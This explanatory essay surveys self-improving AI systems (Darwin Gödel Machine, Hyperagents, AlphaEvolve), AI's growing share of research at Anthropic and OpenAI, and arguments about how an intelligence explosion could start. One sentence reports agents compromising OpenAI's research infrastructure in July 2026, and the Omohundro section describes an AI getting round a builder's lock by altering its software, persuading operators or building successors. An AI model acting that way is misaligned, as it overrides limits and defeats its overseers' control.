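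The best agent still outperformed the original scaffold after a change of model, but the size of its advantage varied a lot. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, it scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model from Anthropic, compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. Gains also carried over between benchmarks, though unevenly. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original score, but the one that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

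A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and it's unclear how far a longer one would have gone. But the model is clearly a limit. Since then, better models have probably raised SWE-bench scores more than self-written scaffolds. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, models went from scoring in the low single digits to saturating the benchmark within two years.

Other researchers have since changed the search itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. This makes sense because the agent in the archive that programs best may not produce the best descendants. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

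### Hyperagents: editing the procedure for improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but it follows a hand-written procedure for turning test results into instructions for the next change, and its agents can't edit that procedure. The arrangement works for programming because an agent that programs better is also better at editing its own code. It would work less well for poetry, since writing better poems doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its code.

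*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and several universities, removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part solves tasks and another modifies the whole program, including itself. The language model inside stays frozen. In the main experiments, the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parents also stay fixed.

On Polyglot the new system rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to its predecessor's, although nobody had designed it for programming. Two other tasks test the idea better. In one, the agent reads AI research papers and predicts whether a conference accepted them. The best agents got 71% right, while an existing hand-designed reviewer got 63% and random guessing would get about half. The first agent scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning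 the format. In the other task, the agent writes the reward function that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. Agents practised on getting the robot to walk forward, then had to make it raise its body as high as possible. Hyperagents nearly always got it to jump, while agents from a hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine often only got it to stand tall.

When the researchers kept the original improvement procedure fixed, the paper review score stayed at zero and the robot score reached 0.213, compared with 0.372 for the full system, so editing the procedure mattered. But the hand-customised version scored 59% on paper review and 0.348 on the robot task, and neither score differed from the hyperagents' by a statistically significant amount. The system adapted itself to a new field about as well as human engineers had adapted it by hand, which is a useful but modest result.

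Zhang and colleagues tested whether a system can learn a general ability to improve. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot tasks and moved them to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvement procedure and allowed 50 rounds of changes to the part that solves tasks. The median score stayed at zero when they started from the original agent, but reached 0.630 when they started from the transferred hyperagents. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave 0.620, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.100.

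The procedure had mainly learned to keep good records. The hyperagents had written a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for storing notes about what had worked. In one note, they recorded that generation 65 had over-corrected. The next version accepted 94% of papers and got only 52% right, down from 61% two generations earlier, so they proposed stricter criteria for rejection.

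However, the advantage mostly disappeared in a longer run. After 200 rounds with an editable procedure, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the ones that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. If better improvement procedures kept producing better ones, we would expect the early lead to grow. The researchers suggest that the benchmark may get harder near the top, which would hide some of the difference. They say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

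### AlphaEvolve improves other programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, resembles these systems but doesn't edit its own models or search procedure. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. A language model writes variations of some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the best go on to the next round.

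People do a good deal of work before the loop starts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, some initial code and the evaluator. In the projects that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) follows, experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The baseline is typically a simple, unoptimised program, so the size of the gain depends partly on how poor that program was. Progress on any one problem must stop at the best possible score, if not before.

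AlphaEvolve's approach doesn't seem to depend on one company's private system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But solving one problem doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at solving the next.

AlphaEvolve could improve itself indirectly. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among its uses. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices in data centres, so progress on these problems can make the next model cheaper to train, and AlphaEvolve can then use that model.

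| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Example of a gain | Did gains carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | Model, scoring | 3-SAT: 21.2% to 75.1% | Yes, to five new tasks, though barely to one |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | Model, tests, choice of parents | SWE-bench: 20.0% to 50.0% | Yes, to other models and benchmarks, unevenly |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its improvement procedure | Model, tasks, tests, choice of parents | Paper review: 71%, against 63% for a hand-designed reviewer | Yes, but the head start faded |
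| AlphaEvolve | Solutions to a given problem | Model, search procedure, evaluator | Varies by problem | Only indirectly, through better computing |

In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) found that the self-improving agents of the time relied mostly on "fixed, human-designed loops". Hyperagents have since made one more part of the loop editable, but people still choose the tasks and write the tests. Every system in the table also needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly and often.

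### How much AI contributes to its successors

An AI company can change everything these systems hold fixed. Its researchers design new learning algorithms, train new weights and buy new hardware, and they increasingly use the current model to do it.

Anthropic reported in its June essay that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI had increased their output about fourfold, an estimate the company also considers somewhat too high.

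Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold speedup is unlikely in real training, but the comparisons between models and with people are still fair.

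In a more ambitious experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

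Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this, but a researcher who let them make every decision would replace many good choices with worse ones.

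OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports similar results. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI per day. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

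These interventions matter because the slow parts of a process limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a project takes ten hours, and people spend two of them choosing what to try and judging the results. If AI does the other eight hours' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project still takes two hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

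People also sometimes stop the loop on purpose. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it intended to deploy.

### Research without a score

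OpenAI announced in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention this announcement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* when explaining why they wanted a harder test. They point out that most of the evidence for automated research comes from tasks with a fixed score, which much real research lacks.

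For a study published in August, researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit to run the model, and access to processors for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

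They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The human authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time defending the conclusion that nothing worked.

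Feedback didn't help the agents much. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and over about fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

When the second project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, most of the same failures occurred, although that agent had the opposite problem with money and used up its credit in just over two days. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the agents' scaffold based on earlier failures. It made broad changes in response to single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine succeeds at this sort of job, and a likely reason for the difference is that it can test every change on dozens of tasks,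 whereas here a single test took days and needed an expert to grade it.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the scores were so low that a little bias would probably not have changed the verdict.

It's less clear how much the result matters for building better models. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues concede they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents could greatly speed up progress even if they can't write a good NeurIPS paper, at least until the field needs its next big idea.

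Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since August, so the study probably understates what agents can do now. The AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is good evidence that newer models can have original ideas, although people had already posed that question and a computer could check the answer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the main figures from the 18 November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), including that agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. That figure is impressive, but it doesn't overturn the August result, because such tasks are far shorter than a six-day project.

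### Which parts of the loop run without people

OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six stages. These stages also make it easier to see where people are still needed.

| Stage | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | Very little; high-level planning is a minimal share of their output at OpenAI | Set priorities and allocate computing power |
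| Design experiments | Propose reasonable hypotheses, and design experiments for a given goal | Set the goal and the score, and notice when an approach is a dead end |
| Build | Write most of the code at Anthropic | Review code and take over the hardest parts |
| Run | Launch experiments, repair failures and monitor training | Decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy |
| Analyse | Compare results and find many errors | Judge which results to trust |
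| Communicate | Write complete reports, often hard to follow | Ask for clearer ones, and decide what to publish |

Progress within these stages is uneven. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Choosing a goal and judging the result are therefore the least automatic parts of the loop, and the work between them, where a computer can measure success, is the most automatic.

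Long chains of work are also much harder to automate than single tasks. Suppose that building a new model took ten tasks in a row, and that agents had an independent 46% chance of completing each one without help. They would complete the whole chain about once in 2,400 attempts. With a 95% chance per task, they would complete it about 60% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because the real chain is much longer and agents can retry failed steps. Still, a laboratory could need people almost every time it builds a model, and then need them much less often after a seemingly moderate improvement in reliability.

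## Why an intelligence explosion needs a first instance

Suppose an AI laboratory stopped needing people, and its models went on building better models by themselves. With no earlier laboratory of that kind to imitate, it would be the first instance of an intelligence explosion, meaning the earliest case of a self-improving loop that sustains itself. An intelligence explosion needs a first instance because anything that happens must happen for a first time. This doesn't imply that somebody must first build a seed AI, though it's easy to assume that it does.

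### The argument in steps

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Good and Chalmers both rely on a rule that each machine can build a better one, and Chalmers sees that the rule needs a starting case. Neither of them discusses copying, which matters because a system might try to reach an explosion by imitating one. With copying added, the argument goes like this:

1. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems produce more capable AI systems. This is a definition.
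2. The rule "every system of a certain kind builds a better system of that kind" produces nothing until one such system exists. This is logic.
3. A system that copies an explosion it has observed needs an explosion to observe. This is logic too.
4. A chain of copies can't go back for ever, because each round of copying takes at least some minimum time and the universe has a finite age. This is empirical, though hardly anyone would dispute it.
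5. So if an intelligence explosion ever happens, at least one explosion begins without copying another. This follows from the rest.

A rule of this kind has no effect without a first case, so it is not a prediction, though it is easy to mistake for one. Suppose a law required every millionaire to turn two neighbours into millionaires. Everyone in a village with one millionaire would soon be rich, but the law would change nothing in a village with none, even if it were strictly enforced.

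The conclusion would be true even if no explosion ever happened, because it only concerns what must be the case if one does. It also leaves open where the first one happens. If astronomers picked up a detailed radio description of an explosion on another planet, the first explosion on Earth could be a copy, but somewhere there would still have to be an original. (A simulated explosion might serve as the original too.)

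Whether any system fits the rule and whether people can build it are much harder, empirical questions. Chalmers treats them separately from his induction, which starts from a creator, AI₀, that may be a person or a machine. He thinks people will probably get to AI₁, the first system more intelligent than any human, if they create AI by what he calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

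Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be extended to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one example, because nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation is another, because emulating a human brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because people can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. So the first human-level AI might not start an intelligence explosion if the method used to build it can't be extended.

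### What the first case would have to be able to do

Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an explosion, but as Yudkowsky points out, the argument needs far less. A machine could be very good at computer science and still be bad at, say, charming people.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) sets a narrower condition. Its "one clear prerequisite" is an AI smart enough to understand its own design. Ordinary human-level ability might not be enough. An AI that could run a household might be useless in a research laboratory, and if people still had to do the research, progress would continue at the speed of human thought. In Loosemore and Goertzel's account, the explosion starts when "a sufficiently well qualified AGI [artificial general intelligence] turns up for work" at such a laboratory, and everything before that is build-up. They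 would count even a century-long climb to 1,000 times human level as an explosion of sorts.

This line between build-up and explosion looked sharper in 2011 than it does now, because AI systems can now do part of a researcher's job but not all of it. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, yet Claude agents couldn't produce a research paper that experts would accept. Loosemore and Goertzel's standard is an AI that can compete with the best human researchers, so those agents still belonged to the build-up.

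Their prerequisite is probably too strict in another way. The loop needs a system that can build a better one, and the better one may have a completely different design. Yampolskiy notes that people have access to their own source code, in their DNA, and still can't work out how it produces their intelligence. Yet people have built machines that beat them at chess.

Yudkowsky asks how little ability would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced humans, though on one rough estimate this took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers are far more intelligent but can try far fewer designs. An AI could fall between the two if it were a worse designer than a computer scientist but tried many more ideas and used each improvement in its next search. Natural selection could not improve its own search this way, because mutations were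 as blind after *Homo erectus* evolved as they were before.

Yudkowsky sets an upper limit on the ability needed to start an intelligence explosion by imagining an AI equivalent of John von Neumann that thinks very fast and works on many problems in parallel. If that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either, and there would be no explosion. Mice are near the lower limit, since they would do no better than chance at redesigning mice. Yudkowsky guesses that an explosion would take much more than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm, but significantly less than the fast von Neumann. He says this guess comes mostly from ignorance, which seems right.

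Chalmers allows that even a system well below human level could in principle begin the process, as long as it could improve itself or design something better. He doubts that this is obvious in practice, because humans are our clearest example of a creator with this capacity.

Von Neumann's threshold, above which construction can become explosive, is a level of complexity, not intelligence. He guessed that it was millions of parts for machines that assemble other machines, and nobody has a convincing way to convert that into a figure for software.

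| Account | What has to exist first | How capable it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine | Far above every human at everything |
| Loosemore and Goertzel | An AI that understands its own design | Level with the best human researchers |
| Yudkowsky | An AI that puts its improvements back into its own search | Probably well below a fast von Neumann |
| Chalmers | A person or machine that can create something more intelligent than itself | Possibly below human level |
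| Von Neumann | A machine above a critical complexity | Unknown, perhaps millions of parts |

### Starting the loop and sustaining it

In current systems, starting recursive improvement and sustaining it seem to require different levels of ability. STOP's program improved with GPT-4, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got better at modifying agents, but neither led to an intelligence explosion.

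Yudkowsky describes Fermi's nuclear reactor as a simple process to start from, not as evidence about AI. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages. At each stage the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off, until Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the number would keep climbing.

To apply this to AI, suppose that each improvement leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1 and stays constant, one improvement from outside produces a finite total:

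total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If each idea leads to k further ideas on average, one human idea yields a total of 2 ideas, counting itself, when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. A system at 0.99 would look impressive, since every human idea would lead to 99 more, but it would still stop when people stopped supplying ideas. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

This is a toy model, because real improvements differ in size and k would change as the system changed. But it shows why a laboratory full of useful AI, or even a program that improves itself recursively for a while, is not yet a first instance. It also shows that progress towards a first instance could be smooth, with people's contributions achieving more each year, and still end in a real change.

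### Does starting already take superhuman ability?

Yampolskiy reports an objection from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall that a self-improving process needs greater-than-human ability to "get the ball rolling". If so, we would need a superhuman AI to get one. Yampolskiy also mentions critics who say that researchers keep falling for a "bootstrap fallacy" (Hall's phrase), roughly the hope that a weak system can make itself powerful through its own efforts.

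An explosion needs a first instance, and if the objection is correct in its strictest form, there can't be one. That form is hard to believe, since GPT-4 and the Darwin Gödel Machine got some way into the loop without being superhuman engineers. A weaker form, in which only a superhuman system can keep the process going, is still plausible. People would then have to do the work until they had built such a system, perhaps over decades and in large organisations. That would be slow but not circular, because the people wouldn't have to be superhuman themselves.

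Yampolskiy also worries that a system at any level of intelligence may be unable to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. The problem could even get worse as a system improves, if its complexity grows faster than its ability to understand. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle. It is a serious problem for a system that has to understand its whole design at once, but less so for one that can improve one part at a time and test the result, as the self-editing agents do.

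He also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem X. If it rewrites itself and then solves X, the rewriting was part of solving X, so the program could solve X all along, which is a contradiction. But the proof uses "can't solve X" in two senses. At first it means that the program can't solve X as it stands, and by the end it means that the program can't solve X however much further work it does. By the same reasoning, nobody ever learns anything, because a student who can pass an exam after a year of study could "already" pass it.

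A more technical version concerns algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Yampolskiy cites an argument that no program can output another program of greater algorithmic complexity. This is true, give or take a small constant, for a program with no input. But a program that reads data or runs experiments takes in new information. Algorithmic complexity also isn't the same as ability, since a page of random letters has very high algorithmic complexity and can't do anything.

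### Evolution started without a designer

Life is the best evidence that an improving process can start without anyone designing it. In a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky describes the first replicator, perhaps a short strand of RNA that formed by accident in a tidal pool. It was not copied from an earlier replicator, but it made copies of itself, some of which contained errors, and a few of those errors made better replicators. Before replicators existed, he points out, a star that burned longer or brighter had no effect on what the next star was like, so improvements could not accumulate.

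Hanson replied that life more likely than not began before the Earth did. If he's right, life on Earth descends from life somewhere else. As in the broader argument about copying, there still had to be a first instance that wasn't copied from an earlier one.

Evolution shows that a process can produce intelligence without an intelligent designer, and therefore without a seed AI, at its start. Chalmers uses this to argue that people should be able to produce AI too, and much faster, because they can think ahead. Evolution isn't itself an intelligence explosion, though, since an intelligence explosion by definition consists of AI systems. Chalmers also means something more direct than evolution when he writes about one system creating another.

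The evolution of intelligence on Earth is only weak evidence of how likely an accidental start is. Only planets where intelligence evolved have observers, so we would see a success on our own planet even if almost every other planet had failed. Yudkowsky thinks the first appearance of self-replication could plausibly have been an extremely improbable step. The evolution of humans from mouse-like ancestors took only about fifty million years, which is probably too short to include such a step.

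Yampolskiy suggests that a brute-force computer search might find a seed AI by accident if the smallest possible one is very small. It would have to be tiny, because there are already about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text), as many as the lower estimate for organisms, and about 10²⁴⁰⁸ programs of 1,000 bytes. A search that kept and varied its best results, as evolution did, would do much better than blind guessing. But when Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, evolutionary algorithms could design a good radio antenna and were nowhere near designing a spider's brain.

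### Could the start be spread over many people and machines?

The economist Robin Hanson disputes that one system would be first in any important sense. In the debate, he imagines a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and repeat this in secret until it can take over most industries. He asks why anyone should invest, then gives a similar real case. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up.

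Hanson doesn't think Engelbart was missing a crucial idea. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Similarly, he argues that pioneers gained a smaller advantage in each of the three largest accelerations in growth (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) because others could copy them more easily. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave more than 10%. Hanson thought emulations of human brains were more likely to come first.

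Yudkowsky called the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI a "flabbergasting notion". Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the thing that does the designing. He also thought that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and so, like separate species, couldn't pass their improvements on to one another.

The evidence since then leans towards Hanson on sharing. The open-source CodeEvolve, for example, roughly matches AlphaEvolve's published results. Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards Hanson's position after seeing how open-source chess programs sped up progress by sharing algorithms. Loosemore and Goertzel expect an explosion, but they also think it unlikely that a lone inventor would start one or that a team could keep such a long project secret. Still, a handful of companies with enormous data centres is much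 narrower than the whole world economy, so the truth may lie between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views.

The dispute also depends on speed. Yudkowsky considers a leading project whose nearest competitor is seven days behind. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.3% more capable. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. Small leads today are therefore decent evidence about competition at today's pace, but weaker evidence about competition at a much faster one.

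Paquette (2020), in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, reaches a conclusion like Hanson's by a different route. Paquette argues that an AI can't learn what words mean just by reading. People would therefore have to teach a first generation of agents, which would teach the next, so there would be no single first agent. Language models have since learned a great deal from text, which badly weakens the premise, but Paquette may still be right that many agents would pass on what they know.

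Even if Hanson is completely right, an explosion still needs a first instance, which would just be a larger system. In a reactor, k describes the whole pile, and no single uranium atom goes critical first. Similarly, a network of companies, researchers and models could become self-sustaining even if no member could do so alone. Yudkowsky mentions that life may also have begun this way, as a loop of chemicals that each made the next more likely to form, with no single molecule that copied itself.

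The start of an intelligence explosion does not have to be sharp. A child becomes an adult even though nobody can name the day it happens. If there is no exact borderline, Chalmers lets AI₁ be any system above human level that is more intelligent than its creator. Two companies could also cross the line in the same month without copying each other, since the argument requires only that there be at least one uncopied case.

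### What doesn't have to come first

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, seem to disagree. They draw a fault tree, an engineering diagram of how conditions combine to cause a disaster. Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen. One is that people create a seed AI, which, they reasonably note, won't "spontaneously materialize out of thin air".

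A seed AI is necessary in the model because the model is deliberately limited to scenarios that begin with one. The term is used broadly, for an AI that improves itself through hardware as well as software. The tree doesn't show that every possible intelligence explosion has to begin this way.

An intelligence explosion could also start in several ways that don't need a seed AI, meaning an AI that people built to understand and rewrite itself. A company's research loop could need people less and less until it ran without them, even if every model in it was frozen. A fixed system could design a separate successor, as Good's machine does. A large group of emulated brains could do the research, or a program that breeds and tests other programs could eventually produce one that was a better designer than its makers. Nobody has shown that any of these would work, and a seed AI might still be the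 quickest route.

A system that can only copy intelligence explosions it has observed is the one candidate that logic excludes, because it could never be first. It might follow the first explosion very quickly, though, since it would begin with a working example.

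## How a fixed system can produce something better than itself

A fixed system can do more than copy what it sees. It can store and run new programs without changing its own program, or design a separate successor. Either result may be better than the system that produced it.

People have done something similar. According to a page on the Alignment Forum, we are born with the same brains as people fifty thousand years ago, and our progress since then has come from passing on knowledge and infrastructure. This would eventually stop working, according to the same page, because a new discovery would take more knowledge than anyone could gain in a lifetime. A fixed AI could reach a similar limit if its unchanging part had to take in everything the AI had stored.

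### A program that never changes but can run anything

An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. The Python interpreter on a laptop can run a calculator in the morning and a chess engine in the afternoon without any change to its own code. For any program p and input x:

interpreter(p, x) = p(x)

An interpreter is universal if it can run every program that any computer could run, which makes it the software version of a universal Turing machine. So if a much better learner than today's can exist as a program, a universal interpreter from decades ago could run it, given enough memory and time.

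Suppose engineers deliver an interpreter and a search program that writes learning programs, tests them and saves the best one. The first learning program it saves needs 10,000 photographs to learn to recognise a cat. A month later, it saves one that needs 100. The interpreter and the search program have not changed, but the system now needs only a hundredth of the data to learn the same task.

Interpreting a program makes it slower, but a better program can make up for that. A crude sorting program takes about n² steps to sort n items, and a good one takes about n × log₂(n). For a million items, that is 10¹² steps compared with about 20 million, so the good program is about 50,000 times faster. Even if an interpreter makes the good program run 50 times slower, it's still about 1,000 times faster than the crude program running directly on the processor.

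So fixed code doesn't set an upper limit on what a system can do. But the interpreter only runs programs. The ideas for better ones have to come from the search program, and if that never changes either, later improvements may be much harder for it to find than early ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine had this problem when its first agent made all the modifications. A fixed system could avoid the problem by letting one of the programs it has found take over the search, although it might then have a seed AI running inside it.

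A commenter on *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page on the advanced AI reference site Arbital, describes a milder case, an agent that gradually replaces the features it uses to describe its data with better ones. The commenter thinks such an agent might reach human-level intelligence, and points out that this isn't self-modification in the classic sense. A frozen language model that keeps notes on what has worked is a weaker version of this. Its notes work a little like a program that the weights interpret, but no known set of notes makes a weak model perform like a strong one.

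A comment in the LessWrong thread *is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* distinguishes between how deep a self-improving process can reach (source code, machine code, logic gates or physics) and how complex an improvement it can find. Programs inside an interpreter can't reach very deep, but this may not limit them much. Access to the machine code would mostly make them faster, and they can write a better learning method at any level.

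### Building something else instead

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in a short forum post from July 2015, *Self-improvement without self-modification*, that an AI doesn't need access to all of its own code to improve, because it can create sub-agents or modify only part of itself.

Stephen Omohundro had already given a fuller argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagines a system that pursues a goal but has been locked out of its own machine code by its builders. A better system would still achieve more of the goal, so this one has a reason to get round the lock, perhaps by altering the software it runs on or by persuading a human operator to make the changes.

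Omohundro then supposes that the builders give the system a "revulsion" to changing its own machine code. The system could still build improved versions of itself, put new algorithms into external assistants, or hire outside agencies. It could also write an interpreted layer on top of its machine code and reprogram that, which is the interpreter argument again.

An invented example shows why a ban on self-modification leaves most of the gain in place. Suppose an AI can make 100 units of something in a year. If it spent a twentieth of the year rewriting itself to work twice as fast, it would make 190 units in the time left. If it instead spent a tenth of the year building a separate system that works twice as fast, the new system would make 180. A ban on self-modification rules out the first option, but the AI still has a strong reason to build the new system and get 180 units instead of 100.

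This argument is about incentives, so it applies only to a system that compares a wide range of plans by how well they serve its goal. A chess engine has a goal of sorts, but the only plans it compares are chess moves. Omohundro also acknowledges that builders might close the loopholes if they formulated the restrictions "extremely carefully". Even with the incentive, an AI can build a better system only if it knows how.

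Arbital gives a human example of the same behaviour: we can't rewrite how our brains do arithmetic, so we built calculators. Its page is about a proposed kind of powerful AI that runs on algorithms people understand and doesn't extensively modify itself. Such an AI might get its advantage simply from running on a very large cluster of computers. According to the page, intending to build one isn't enough, because if it would prefer to think very differently from how it does, it might make its own equivalent of a calculator. People might then have to supervise it constantly, and could still miss some cases.

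Unlike a calculator, a successor can also take over designing the next system. In Chalmers's induction, each AI only has to create one better AI, and none has to change itself. A line of fixed systems could therefore reach the same level of intelligence as a single system that kept rewriting itself.

### AIXI, an ideal agent with no need to change

The best-known theoretical fixed system is AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) describes AIXI as maximally intelligent on a formal measure and suggests that a society of competing AIs would increasingly resemble a society of AIXIs.

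AIXI works in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It treats the world as an unknown computer program, and chooses each action as follows:

1. It finds every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far, given its past actions.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more.
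3. It uses these weights to work out the value of every possible plan.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process with the new observation.

The value of a plan is:

value = sum over all remaining programs q of 2^(−length of q) × (total reward from the plan if q is the world)

Suppose only two programs fit the evidence: A, which is 10 bits long, and B, which is 13. A's weight is 2³ = 8 times B's. Turning left would earn 5 if A is true and 0 if B is true, while turning right would earn 4 if A is true and 10 if B is true. Left is worth 8 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 40 and right is worth 8 × 4 + 1 × 10 = 42, so AIXI turns right. If it then earns 4, it has ruled out B, and at the next such junction it will turn left. The formula is the same, and AIXI's behaviour has changed only because its record of the past now includes that result.

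AIXI has no need to rewrite itself because no other agent scores higher on Hutter's measure. This measure is an agent's expected performance averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so AIXI's actions cannot change its own program. AIXI's stability is therefore partly an assumption of the model, and it tells us little about whether a physical AI that might be able to edit its own program would do so.

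No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and some run forever without producing the next observation. No general procedure can identify them all, so AIXI can't complete its first step.

Hutter's computable version considers only programs up to a certain length and gives each one a limited time to run. The computation needed for each action still doubles with every extra bit of length. Even with a tiny limit of 100 bits, it would have to try about 10³⁰ programs before every action. More practical approximations replace the full search with sampling and a narrower class of models. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and others published one that learned noughts and crosses, a simple kind of poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man without being given the rules of any of them.

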